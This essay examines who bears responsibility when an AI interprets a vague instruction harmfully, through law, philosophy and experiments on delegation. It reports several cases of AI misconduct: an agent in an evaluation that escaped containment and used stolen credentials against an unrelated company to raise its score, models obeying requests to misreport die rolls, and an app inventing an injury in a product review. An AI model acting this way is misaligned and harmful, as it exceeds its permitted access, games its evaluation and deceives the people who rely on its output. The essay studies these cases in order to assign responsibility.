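# Who is responsible when an AI fills in a vague instruction and the result does harm

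## What is the difference between executing an instruction and interpreting it?

AI systems that write text, make images or carry out tasks take instructions in ordinary language, which leaves a lot out. The system fills the gaps, and sometimes what it adds hurts someone, as when an invented claim ruins a business or bad advice leads to a burn. The person who gave the instruction, the companies behind the system and occasionally the injured person may be responsible. Philosophers approach the problem through theories of shared action and delegation, and lawyers through the rules on negligence, defective products and people who act for others. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, observes that once people rely on these systems for drafting and recommendations, it may become unclear how to divide responsibility between them and the companies. This is partly because the system contributes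 much more to the result of some requests than others.

### One blender, three requests

Suppose a user wants to post a review of their blender on a shopping site. If they write the whole review and ask an AI system to correct the spelling and grammar, the system chooses commas and verb endings, and perhaps replaces a word. If they list some complaints (the motor is loud, the lid leaks, customer service never replied) and ask for a review that covers them, the system chooses the order and tone, including how angry to sound about the lid. If they type only the product's name and the word "review", the system has to decide whether the review is good or bad, who is supposedly speaking, how long that person has owned the blender, and what happened when they used it.

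People do send requests this bare. *In the Matter of Rytr LLC*, the US Federal Trade Commission's 2024 complaint against an AI writing service, describes a session in which a user entered little more than "dog shampoo" and the service produced a delighted dog owner's account of a shinier coat. The commission set aside its order in the case in December 2025.

Executing an instruction means producing what it already specifies, with few choices left to the system. Interpreting it means choosing content, means or goals that it left open. The range of those choices is the system's latitude. The difference is one of degree: the dictated request is close to pure execution and the name-only request is nearly all interpretation, but even "correct this" leaves the system to work out what correcting covers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI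 company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, calls for reading requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want its substance changed. By that standard, a system that adds a new complaint to the dictated review has gone well beyond its instruction. *Claude's Constitution* also calls for Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, which lets the user make some of the choices.

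### Latitude over what?

A system that is free to choose the wording decides how to express what the user has already decided to say, while one that is free to choose the facts decides what to assert. The request that gives only the blender's name almost forces the system to make claims about a product it has never used.

When an AI system can act, an instruction may leave it to choose the means, or even the goal. Suppose a user has an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, with access to email and a browser. "Get my money back for this blender" specifies the goal but not the means, so the agent might write politely to the seller, dispute the card payment, or post hostile reviews until the seller gives in. "Sort out this blender business" doesn't specify the goal either. The user may want a refund, a repair or a public warning to other buyers.

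An AI's freedom to choose how it carries out an instruction can be enough by itself to cause a lot of damage. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) cites a cybersecurity agent whose operators had switched off its safety classifiers to measure its raw ability. Its task was to score well in an evaluation. To get a higher score, it escaped its containment and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of an unrelated company, taking roughly 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days.

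The kinds of latitude also overlap. If the user lists "the lid leaks" and the system writes "the lid fails under pressure", the system has both chosen the wording and added a new claim.

Most real requests are probably closer to the list version than to either extreme. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which annotators who had to convey a complete instruction through a chat window did so only 34% of the time. In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), Yang, Shi and colleagues drew up 60 plausible requirements for three jobs (explaining code, advising travellers, describing products), wrote prompts that each stated only half of the requirements for a job, and checked whether the outputs met the other half. The models met an unstated requirement almost perfectly in 41.1% of cases. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements, but 22.9% for requirements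 that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a warning about the weather.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger models in the study guessed better, so the percentages are surely out of date. The study's finding about updates matters more for responsibility. When a developer updated a model, it was almost twice as likely to get sharply worse at meeting unstated requirements as at meeting stated ones. One update of OpenAI's GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that a reader could skim. So a user can type the same words in May and in August and get different content because the company updated the model in between.

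### The harmful feature

Suppose the blender review goes online with the false statement "the lid flew off and cut my hand." Shoppers read it, orders fall, and the small firm that makes the blender loses a season's income. The review's complaint about the motor was true, and its paragraph about the colour was padding. The invented injury is the harmful feature, meaning the part of the review that caused the damage.

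The amount a user typed doesn't settle who supplied the harmful detail. One user might write four hundred words on tone, length and layout, with every real complaint in detail, and the system might still add a false claim that the product cut the user's hand. The system was interpreting when it added that claim. Another user types "say this blender cut my hand, one star", and the system writes two polished paragraphs around the lie. That user supplied the entire falsehood, despite writing little of the text. Counting words would misjudge both users' contributions. Hilbert's test is better because it depends on whether the user's instructions "dominated" the harmful output, with responsibility rising as a person's intention becomes more specific.

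Some users push a model toward a result without specifying how to reach it. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) describes a user who prompts a model to "demonstrate" that some intervention works, asks for supporting references, and then presents the text as an objective summary of the evidence. The user never asked for fabricated references, but they fit the request well. Similarly, a blender owner who asks for "the most damaging review possible" hasn't asked for false claims, though they could make the review more damaging.

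### The parties, and the instructions the user cannot see

The user gave the instruction and, in the blender case, posted the result. The deployer is the business that offers the AI system to users or uses it itself, here the owner of a review-writing app. The developer trained the underlying model and may also be the deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The victim is whoever is harmed. For the review's claim about a cut hand, that is the blender's maker. If the review also claims that the blender is safe for boiling soup, the victim may be a shopper who gets burned. A user who asks for advice and follows it can also be the victim.

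The user's text is rarely the only instruction an AI receives. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) point out in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, their study of AI services' contracts, that companies write system prompts, which are standing instructions that the software combines with whatever the user types. Many of these instructions are mundane, such as one Lawfare quotes from the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 about when to leave out bullet points. Lawfare adds that Anthropic publishes such prompts while other labs keep theirs private. Askell and colleagues want Claude to assume, unless the context indicates otherwise, that the user may be unable to see the instructions from the business running the app.

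The review app might have a hidden system prompt that tells the AI to write in the first person and include a vivid personal experience. In that case, the user who gave only a name didn't ask for an injury, but the app's owner asked for something close to one. It is therefore too early to conclude that "the AI made it up" before someone has read the system prompt, because a detail the user didn't request may still come from someone else's instruction.

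Training shapes the output more diffusely. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with astronomically many sides, which the company weights without choosing the words that come up, and holds the company responsible for the risks it knew or should have known about. On this view, some human intention always lies behind an output. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), by contrast, argues that a user's instruction and a system's own decision can become so intertwined that nobody can tell which of them produced a given output. This worry seems overstated in the blender case. If the companies keep the user's request and the system prompt on record, reading them will show whether anyone asked for an accident, even if nobody learns why the model chose a cut hand over a burnt-out motor. The worry is more serious where a system has adapted to one user over a long period.

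### What "responsible" can mean

Causing a harm is the least demanding sense of responsibility. The user's post, the model's sentence and the developer's training run all caused the maker's loss, because it would not have happened if any of them had been missing. Being blameworthy also requires a fault, such as posting a review without reading it, or continuing to sell an app after customers have complained that it invents accidents. Having to answer for a harm means owing an explanation and a correction, and the user whose name is on the review owes the maker both, even after an honest mistake. Someone who did nothing wrong, such as an insurer, can still have to pay.

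Klenk discusses an argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that a writer who relies on AI can still be blamed if the text goes wrong, but doesn't earn equal praise if it goes well. Even if that is right about blame, it doesn't settle who should compensate the blender's maker.

For compensation, the usual legal route is negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets out what an injured person must ordinarily prove in the United States. Take the shopper whom the soup burned, suing the owner of the review app:

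- **Duty.** The owner owed shoppers a duty of care, the legal obligation to act as a reasonable person would to avoid foreseeable harm to others.
- **Breach.** The owner fell short of it, say by never checking what the app invents about safety.
- **Causation.** Without that failure, the burn would not have happened.
- **Foreseeability.** The owner could reasonably have anticipated an injury of this sort. American lawyers usually treat this as part of "proximate cause".
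- **Damage.** The shopper suffered a loss that courts recognise.

A burn easily counts as damage in a negligence claim. The blender's maker would have a harder time bringing one, because courts are generally less willing to hear claims over lost revenue alone.

Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. Someone injured by a defective product can recover damages from the commercial seller however careful the seller was, partly because a business is often better able to bear the loss or insure against it. Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. The standard example is an employer who has to pay when an employee causes a crash while driving on company business.

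Nobody can currently sue an AI system, and it owns nothing to pay with. Burges Salmon's *Should AI be given legal personality?* describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations, such as owning property, entering contracts, and suing and being sued. Companies, a river in New Zealand and some temples in India have it. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has raised the idea for AI as a "potentially radical option" without proposing it, according to Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025). SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel under a senior judge, takes the position that an AI cannot owe duties or be liable in English law. No one is vicariously liable for the AI's own acts, though an employer may be for an employee who uses it.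 Unless a person or company pays, the victim bears the loss.

### Two simple answers

One view is that the user is always responsible, because the system is a tool. AI companies write this into their contracts. Pandit and colleagues found that, as of November 2025, the terms of six services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all made the user solely responsible for the outputs. GitHub's terms for its coding assistant Copilot also make the user fully responsible for its suggestions, according to *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026).

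This works well for the dictated review, but a hammer adds no content of its own, so the comparison does not explain why the name-only user should answer alone for a cut hand they neither asked for nor could have ruled out. Pandit and colleagues note that a user who gets a bad output can only "change inputs and hope for the best", while the company controls the model and the hidden prompt. The name-only user did choose to post the review and could have read it first, so they bear some responsibility, but hardly all of it. The contract is also of limited help because the blender's maker never agreed to it. And courts do not always hold the user responsible. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) cites a case in which a company was held liable for what its website's chatbot wrote because the company had presented the chatbot as an assistant.

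The opposite rule, that the company is always responsible, fits the name-only review but not the dictated one, where the user wrote the lie and the system only corrected the punctuation. Peter Henderson, in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), pointed out that a model's creator could argue that a user had repurposed the system through elaborate prompting, and so broken the causal link between the company and the harm. The UK taskforce's non-binding statement of July 2026, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, also separates the cases. Under it, a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Liability for misuse by a bad actor is unlikely unless the system was obviously dangerous or the company failed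 to prevent misuse it could and should have stopped.

Courts can also divide fault by percentages, so they don't have to choose between the user and the company. "The company" may be more than one firm. In the blender case, one business wrote the hidden line asking for a vivid experience, and another trained a model that responds to such a request by inventing an accident.

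## Does giving a vague instruction make a person less responsible?

The user who typed only a blender's name and got back a story about a cut hand can argue in their defence that they neither asked for an injury nor expected one. Philosophers usually tie blame to control over one's actions and some awareness of their consequences. This user seems to have had little of either, while the user who dictated the lie had plenty of both. On this view, a vague instruction reduces responsibility because someone or something else made the choice that caused the harm.

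Many people think a vague instruction makes a person less responsible. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave about 160 British and American participants a story in which an AI hacks into bank accounts, and asked them to rate how much blame the user and the AI each deserved, from 0 to 100. When the user had told the AI to make money by hacking accounts, the user scored 86.7 and the AI 47.4. When the user had only told it to make money and the AI had chosen to hack, the user's score fell to 49.7 and the AI's rose to 73.7. The user's score was practically the same, 49.4, when the AI chose the goal as well, so the user's blame depended on whether they had specified the crime.

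Those scores also depend on things other than what the user did. In a later experiment, the researchers kept the instruction to make money but described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame dropped to 28.2, although the user had done the same thing. I expect a jury would be swayed just as easily, so the scores are better evidence of how people will react than of how much blame the user deserves.

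### The king and the archbishop

In December 1170 Henry II of England lost his temper in front of his household over Thomas Becket, the archbishop of Canterbury, with whom he had quarrelled for years. According to legend, he shouted, "Will no one rid me of this turbulent priest?" A biographer of the time instead has him complaining that the traitors at his court let a low-born cleric treat their lord with contempt. Neither version contains an order. Four knights crossed the Channel and killed Becket in his cathedral. Henry later swore that he had neither commanded nor wanted the death, but he accepted that his anger had prompted it, and he did penance.

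One reason not to excuse a vague user is that vagueness can make responsibility easier to deny without giving up much control. A king who tells armed men whom he wants gone, and leaves the rest to them, still has a great deal of control, but he can deny having given an order. Politicians can do the same with legislation. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, quote the political scientist Morris Fiorina's argument that legislators who give an agency a general mandate to regulate "avoid or at least disguise their responsibility" for what it then decides.

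Henry may only have been ranting. He could have said the same words whether he wanted a murder or sympathy, so legal responsibility depends on what the speaker knew and what he did about it.

Wilful ignorance is the most serious possibility short of actual knowledge. The US Supreme Court set out a test for it in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about a deep fryer. A person must believe there is a high probability that something is true, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. In that case, a company had copied a rival's fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The court treated the company as if it had known about the patent. A blender firm would be in a similar position if it strongly suspected that its review app made up injury claims about competitors, and set the app to post automatically so that nobody at the firm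 would see the reviews. Failing to read the reviews out of laziness would not meet the test.

A person can be reckless without trying to stay ignorant. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on for their criminal law, defines a reckless person as one who consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Someone who has watched the app invent two accidents and posts the next review unread is probably reckless. A person who has never heard of an AI inventing anything is not, but may still be negligent if a reasonable person would have known of the risk.

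A person has plausible deniability when their words fit an innocent purpose well enough that outsiders cannot prove a guilty one. Because it concerns only the evidence, it has no legal test of its own and does not make anyone less guilty. A useful check is to ask whether an honest person with the same stated aim would have left the same thing out of the instruction, and what they would do on seeing the result. For example, if an AI drafting a product review made up the line "the lid flew off and cut my hand", an honest reviewer would delete it.

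### Do people use vagueness to cheat?

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a standard measure of dishonesty. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent per point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

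Study 1 randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. People in one group reported the rolls themselves. The other three groups had a simple program report them, and each gave the program less explicit instructions than the one before.

| How participants reported | What they had to specify | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Each number | About 95% |
| By writing rules | The number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
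| By choosing training data | Which of three sets of sample reports (honest, sometimes inflated, all sixes) the program should learn from | About 50% |
| By setting a dial | A goal between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Study 2 repeated the experiment with 801 people and let those in the delegation groups report for themselves if they preferred. About half delegated, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in Study 1.

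Participants in Study 1 were randomly assigned to a method, so the difference between the rule-writers and the dial-setters comes from the method, not the people. A rule-writer who wanted the extra money had to enter something like "if the die shows 2, report 6". A dial-setter only had to set the dial to favour profit. Apparently, quite a few people who would not spell out a lie were willing to get one by setting a dial. The rule-writers also cheated more than people who reported in person, which the researchers had not predicted, so delegating to a machine makes some difference even when the instruction is explicit.

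Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so about 14% of participants would have counted as honest if they had set it at random, close to the 15% observed. But the settings do not look random. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release for the study, reports that between a third and a half of the dial-setters who cheated did so to the fullest extent, compared with the one in six expected from random settings. The main results also held when the researchers relabelled the dial and when they analysed the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories. The effect is real, though some people who chose middle settings may have thought they were making a reasonable compromise.

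A more important limit comes from Study 3, in which 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, as people do with a chatbot. About a quarter asked for cheating, judging by the reports they later said they had wanted. That is close to the rate among people who wrote rules and far below the rate among those who set a dial. Participants also asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a human assistant. People can be as vague as they like in a text box, so the chance to be vague cannot be enough by itself to make most people cheat. Having to compose a sentence may remind people that they are being dishonest, but the study did not test that.

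However, when independent readers classified the same instructions, they judged 40% of them dishonest. Either these readers were too suspicious, or some writers had hinted at more than they later admitted to wanting. The data don't show which explanation is right, and a court would face roughly the same uncertainty.

### Would the knights have refused?

Köbis and colleagues then gave the written instructions to 975 human assistants and to GPT-4, and paid the humans for matching what the writer wanted. Both groups nearly always followed honest instructions. When the instruction called for full cheating, humans complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%. In a second game, where participants reported their earnings for a "tax" that went to the Red Cross, humans complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 61%. In further tests with the die-roll game, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time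 and Llama 3.3 79%. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls at the end of the user's message, but a dishonest user is unlikely to add one.

All these models date from 2023 and 2024. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) has results for current ones, though it measured whether AI agents cheat without being asked, not whether they obey a request to cheat. When a teammate agent stayed silent, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time. An average for "machines" is of little use to a user when models differ this much. A user can also get a dishonest result by choosing a model that cheats unasked and giving it an innocent instruction.

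A human assistant is a safeguard because a clerk whose employer hints at fraud may refuse or ask what the employer means. If an AI system goes ahead without doing either, a hint works as well as an order, and it is hard to see why the user who hinted should be less responsible than one who gave the order.

### Delegating to people and to dice

Long before they had AI, people used human agents to get selfish results without having to ask for them. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired someone to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when hired agents made the decision, in many cases close to nothing. According to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, participants tended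 to pick the agents who would give away the least. Similarly, when Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent by its past die-roll reports, participants preferred the dishonest agents.

Bartling and Fischbacher tested whether delegating also protects the person who delegates. Swiss students played in groups of four, with 20 points to divide in each group. Player A could give everyone 5 points, give A and B 9 each and the other two players 1 each, or let B choose between those two splits. One of the other two players could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

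When A chose the unfair split, A lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When A let B decide and B chose the same split, A lost only 1.31 and B lost 3.96. Players in A's role recognized this advantage, and 56% of them delegated when they could be punished, compared with 17% when they could not.

In another version, A could let a computerised die decide, with a 40% chance of the unfair split. When the die produced the unfair split, A lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when A chose it directly. Using the die therefore reduced A's punishment by about a third, less than the reduction of more than two-thirds when A delegated the choice to a person.

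An AI system selects among options as player B does, but like the die, it has no points to lose. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) offers some evidence that an AI is more like the die: after a bad moral outcome, participants held a person more responsible when that person's teammate was an AI rather than a human. But Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI more than they blamed the user who had only asked for money. Some philosophers worry that such cases leave nobody to hold responsible, which they call a responsibility gap.

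Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a formula that divides responsibility according to how much each player's move raised the probability of the bad outcome. Suppose an observer expects a 30% chance of the unfair split before anyone moves. A delegates to B, and the observer thinks 40% of people in B's position choose unfairly, so A has added 10 percentage points. B then chooses the unfair split, raising the probability to 100% and adding 60 points. A's share is 10/70, or one-seventh, and B's is six-sevenths. The formula assigns no responsibility to chance, so if A uses a die and this raises the risk, A is fully responsible.

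I think the formula assigns A too little responsibility in the human case. If people in B's position were no worse than the 30% the observer started with, A would get no responsibility, even though A could have reduced the probability to zero by choosing the fair split. The formula's treatment of the die is useful for AI, though. Hilbert compares a language model to a die that the company has weighted, which suggests that the company belongs in the calculation too. Because the company chose the weights of the die the user rolls, the user can reasonably assign some of the responsibility to the company, but not to the die.

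Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people cooperated more when they acted through artificial agents in a game where everyone risks a loss unless the group contributes enough to a common fund. This is consistent with the die-roll results, where honesty fell most when the instruction let people avoid naming the wrongdoing.

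### Blame without credit

If the blender review had been well written, accurate and useful to thousands of shoppers, few people would have given the user credit for typing a product name. It may then be unfair to blame the user when the review does harm.

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that using AI can reduce the credit a person deserves for a good result without reducing the blame they deserve for a harmful one. A person has to put in effort, show some talent or make a sacrifice to deserve credit, while recklessness or negligence is enough for blame. AI removes much of the effort, but it doesn't make publishing something harmful without checking it any less careless.

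Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, put the idea to 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. In their story, someone called Robin enters some short prompts into a language model, skims the resulting blog post and publishes it. The post turns out to be either very helpful or full of harmful disinformation. In a comparison version, Robin writes the post by hand using information from the internet, then skims and publishes it in the same way. (An error spoiled this comparison in Singapore.)

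Participants gave Robin less credit for using a standard model than for writing by hand. The difference was 24.7 points out of 100 in the United States, 18.5 in Britain and 11.8 in China. Using the model did not reduce blame in any of the three countries. British participants blamed Robin 11.4 points more for using it, while blame did not change significantly in the United States or China. When the model had been trained on Robin's own earlier writing, credit was not significantly lower than for writing by hand.

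In the survey, using AI changed only how much credit Robin received. That is a narrower finding than the word "asymmetry" suggests, because participants gave Robin more blame than credit even when no AI was involved. Earp and colleagues also warn that ratings on two different scales are hard to compare directly. Robin skimmed the post in every version, and the prompts were always short, so the survey cannot show whether a longer prompt or a careful read would have changed the blame.

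There is also a philosophical objection. If Robin earns little credit because the good ideas were not Robin's, it seems Robin should also get less blame, because the bad ideas were not Robin's either. The best reply is that Robin is to blame for publishing without a proper check, not for thinking up the disinformation. I find that convincing, but it limits the blame. Robin answers for errors that a reasonable check would have caught, not for those that only a specialist could have spotted, and careless publishing is still a lesser wrong than deliberate lying. A practical problem, which Earp and colleagues point out, is that people who expect full blame and little credit have a reason to hide that they used AI.

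Vagueness seemed to excuse the user in Carro and Lagnado's bank story, but it didn't excuse Robin. The difference may be that Robin had the post on screen before it hurt anyone, while the user who asked an AI to make money had no similar chance to stop the hack.

### Which kinds of vagueness excuse?

A user has a good excuse if they left a detail unspecified for an ordinary reason and could not reasonably have anticipated the harm. Suppose someone asks an AI how to clean a blender and forwards the answer to a friend. The answer contains a mistake about the seals that no layperson would notice, and the friend's blender leaks and ruins a worktop. The user is not to blame, though they should warn the friend as soon as they learn of the mistake.

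To be blamed for the harm, the user must have had reason to expect harm of roughly this kind, at a level of risk worth doing something about. Knowing that AI systems make mistakes is not enough. Everybody knows that cars crash, and we don't blame a passenger for getting into a taxi. A line of small print about possible errors does not meet this standard for every error.

By this standard, the name-only reviewer seems more responsible than they did at the start. They could not have predicted a cut hand, but they could have known that any personal experience the app described would be made up, because it has never used a blender. By asking it for a customer's review and posting the result unread, they were careless about the risk of fabrication, which is the risk that came true. They are still less culpable than the person who dictated the lie, and the app's owner also bears considerable responsibility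 for building a service to produce such reviews.

An AI agent may act without giving the user a draft to read, so any carelessness by the user has to be in the goal they set and the permissions they gave. "Get my money back for this blender" is a harmless instruction to an agent that can only draft a letter, but a reckless one if the agent can post under the user's name without approval and the user knows it has a record of posting abuse.

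Being vague because it is convenient should not reduce a person's responsibility at all. The dial-setter who wanted the sixes, but would have been embarrassed to ask for them in writing, was uncomfortable only with stating the request. This motive is hard to prove from a single vague prompt, because someone without it could have typed the same words. The user's next actions are often better evidence. Someone who asks for a review five times, gets four dull ones and posts the fifth, which describes blood on the worktop, has chosen to claim an injury even though the prompt never mentioned one.

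## Can a person and an AI share responsibility?

A user types only a blender's name into an AI app, the app writes a review that includes an invented story about a cut hand, and the user posts it. If two people had divided the work this way, most of us would say they had produced the review together and should both answer for it. This is harder to say about a person and an AI system, because they may not be acting together at all, and the AI may not be the kind of thing that can be responsible.

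### What it takes to act together

Two strangers who happen to walk side by side down a street are not going for a walk together, though from a distance they may look just like two friends who are. The philosopher Michael Bratman explains the difference by the way the friends' intentions interlock. On his account, Anna and Ben share an intention to write a review under these conditions:

- Anna intends that they write it, and Ben intends that they write it.
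- Each of them intends that they do so because of both intentions, and through plans that mesh, meaning that there is some way to carry out both plans.
- All of this is common knowledge between them.

Anna's and Ben's plans mesh if she cares only about mentioning the noise and he cares only about keeping the review short, but not if she wants every word to be true and he wants to make up an injury.

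The name-only request falls well short of Bratman's conditions. The user intends to get a review, not to write one jointly with the app, and the app can produce it without anything like an intention that "we" write it. A long drafting session comes closer, especially if the system asks what the user is trying to achieve and adjusts its plan to the answer. The conditions do not rule out machines in principle, but meeting them would not make the machine responsible, just as a four-year-old can bake a cake with a parent without being to blame if it burns.

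Margaret Gilbert thinks people act together only when they have made a joint commitment, which gives each of them obligations to the others. If Anna and Ben are on a walk together and Ben goes home halfway through without a word, Anna can fairly rebuke him, because he could not end the commitment on his own. A user who closes the review app halfway through has not wronged it. The app cannot owe the user anything either, but the company behind it can, so a user who feels let down by the review has a complaint against the company.

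A group can also act as a single agent, which in philosophy means anything that pursues goals based on some picture of its surroundings. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) builds on earlier work with Philip Pettit and argues that the group as a whole must have states that work like beliefs, states that work like goals, and a capacity to act on the goals in light of the beliefs. List infers that a group meets these conditions when we cannot explain its behaviour well without treating it as an agent. Firms and states qualify, but pedestrians on a street do not, and neither do workers on strike, who cooperate but remain separate agents.

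The blender user and the app don't form a group agent through one request, because the user's goal and the app's behaviour fully explain the review. A marketing firm whose staff and AI agents work towards a sales target for months might well be a group agent. The responsible party would then be the firm, which is already a legal person.

### Partner, product or agent?

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) uses a looser idea of collaboration. Suppose a parent tells a small child to rake the leaves and checks that it is done properly. The child does most of the work, but the parent sets the goal and can step in, so Nyholm counts this as a collaboration with the parent in charge. If an adult directs a child in a bank robbery in the same way, we hold the adult responsible, even though the child holds the gun. Nyholm thinks self-driving cars and military robots are in the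 child's position, because people choose the machines' goals, watch how they perform, and can stop or update them.

This fits the blender reviews in one respect, because responsibility doesn't depend on who did most of the work. It also allows for more than one responsible human. When a car's owner picks the destination and the manufacturer keeps updating the software, Nyholm says the owner sets the goal and the company determines the means. He doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between them, but he suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands roughly how it works. The blender user could have stopped the review by not posting it. But the app follows its owner's preferences much more than the user's, and the owner understands it much better, having written the hidden prompt and seen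 what the app does for thousands of other customers.

But a person can supervise something without collaborating with it. A car can drive its passenger home without the two sharing any intention. A simpler explanation of the bank robbery is that the adult used the child as an instrument. People often use dogs this way, and we have a good idea of each person's duties. A trainer has to make a police dog controllable and warn about its habits, and a handler has to keep it away from bystanders. Treating the dog or the app as an instrument gives the same verdicts as Nyholm's account without requiring either to be anyone's partner.

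People can also supervise an AI in name only. The cybersecurity agent that escaped its containment took thousands of actions, more than most supervisors could have kept up with. Nyholm accepts that his analysis covers only machines people can control, at least indirectly, and that perhaps nobody is responsible when people have lost control.

Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, object to the word "collaboration". They argue that it assumes parties of similar status, and that respect for human dignity and transparency may require sharply distinguishing real peers from fake ones. An AI system is a commercial product whose behaviour a company designed, and calling it a co-worker makes it easier to forget the company. Klenk warns that people who experience a system as a collaborator may defer to its "judgments" and become less vigilant, even when they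 know it does not understand anything.

Requiring similar status seems too strict, since a surgeon can collaborate with a first-year trainee. There is also a practical reason to consider the person and the machine together. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* points out that each side's actions may be fine in themselves and still produce a bad result in combination, for instance if neither side monitors the other properly. An app might reasonably write a sample review with an invented anecdote, assuming that the user will replace it with a real one, while the user reasonably assumes that the app only uses facts from the product page. Someone has to look at the whole arrangement to see the problem, but that is the job of the person who designed it, and we can say so without treating the app as a peer. Kropp and Renner's *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility* also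 considers people and machines together, in hospitals, where a robot cannot act unless people deploy and maintain it, and they could not do that work without the robot. This is true, but it doesn't establish who is to blame when a patient is harmed.

List gives AI a much higher status. He thinks a sufficiently autonomous AI system is a new agent, distinct from its makers, and might one day be responsible for what it does. He compares the makers to parents, who make their children who they are but aren't normally responsible for what those children do as adults. In *Group Responsibility* (2019) he had already argued that some organised groups likewise bear responsibility that is not just the sum of their members'. His later paper uses the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing nearly two hundred people. The official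 inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. The manslaughter prosecution of seven senior employees collapsed, partly because communication inside the company was so poor that prosecutors could not prove the seven knew about earlier sailings with open doors. Treating the company as responsible in its own right would have avoided this problem.

Parents, however, cannot retrain a grown child overnight or add standing instructions to every conversation the child has. The comparison with companies also has limits. Holding the ferry company responsible makes sense because it has money to pay with and directors who can take in the criticism and change the procedures. An AI system has no money. As for criticism, Nyholm denied that a car is responsible on the grounds that it could not discuss the case for and against its actions. A chatbot can now do something very like that. If a user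 challenges it about the cut hand, it will probably apologise and offer a corrected version, but it may well invent another injury for the next customer.

List concedes that moral agency requires not only goals but also the ability to reason about right and wrong. He wants regulators to allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to be moral agents, or if some arrangement transfers liability to a person or company. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, says that requiring moral AI is too onerous when there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that transferring liability would fill gaps in responsibility only where there is already an independent reason to hold a group responsible. If that is correct, the AI's own responsibility adds very little, because the company would have to pay for reasons that concern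 the company itself.

### The responsibility gap

The most influential argument that nobody may be responsible comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible only for what they can control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone has control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do. An operator who burns the house down with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
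3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, in response to whatever it meets. The manufacturer cannot predict its behaviour and no manual can list it. Mistakes are part of how the machine learns, so the manufacturer cannot remove them all either.
4. The operator often cannot supervise it, because it works too fast or has information that the operator lacks.
5. So nobody has enough control over some of the machine's actions, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for them.

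Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can prove that the lift will improve on average, but could not have predicted this wait.

Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in 2007 by ruling out each candidate for responsibility. As Nyholm summarises the argument, the programmers cannot fully predict what the weapon will do, the commanding officer's orders do not fully determine its behaviour, and blaming the weapon is pointless because it cannot suffer from punishment. Johannes Himmelreich later gave the definition of a responsibility gap that List adopts: something that can act but cannot be responsible does something for which nobody else is fully responsible, though a normal human being who had done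 it would have been.

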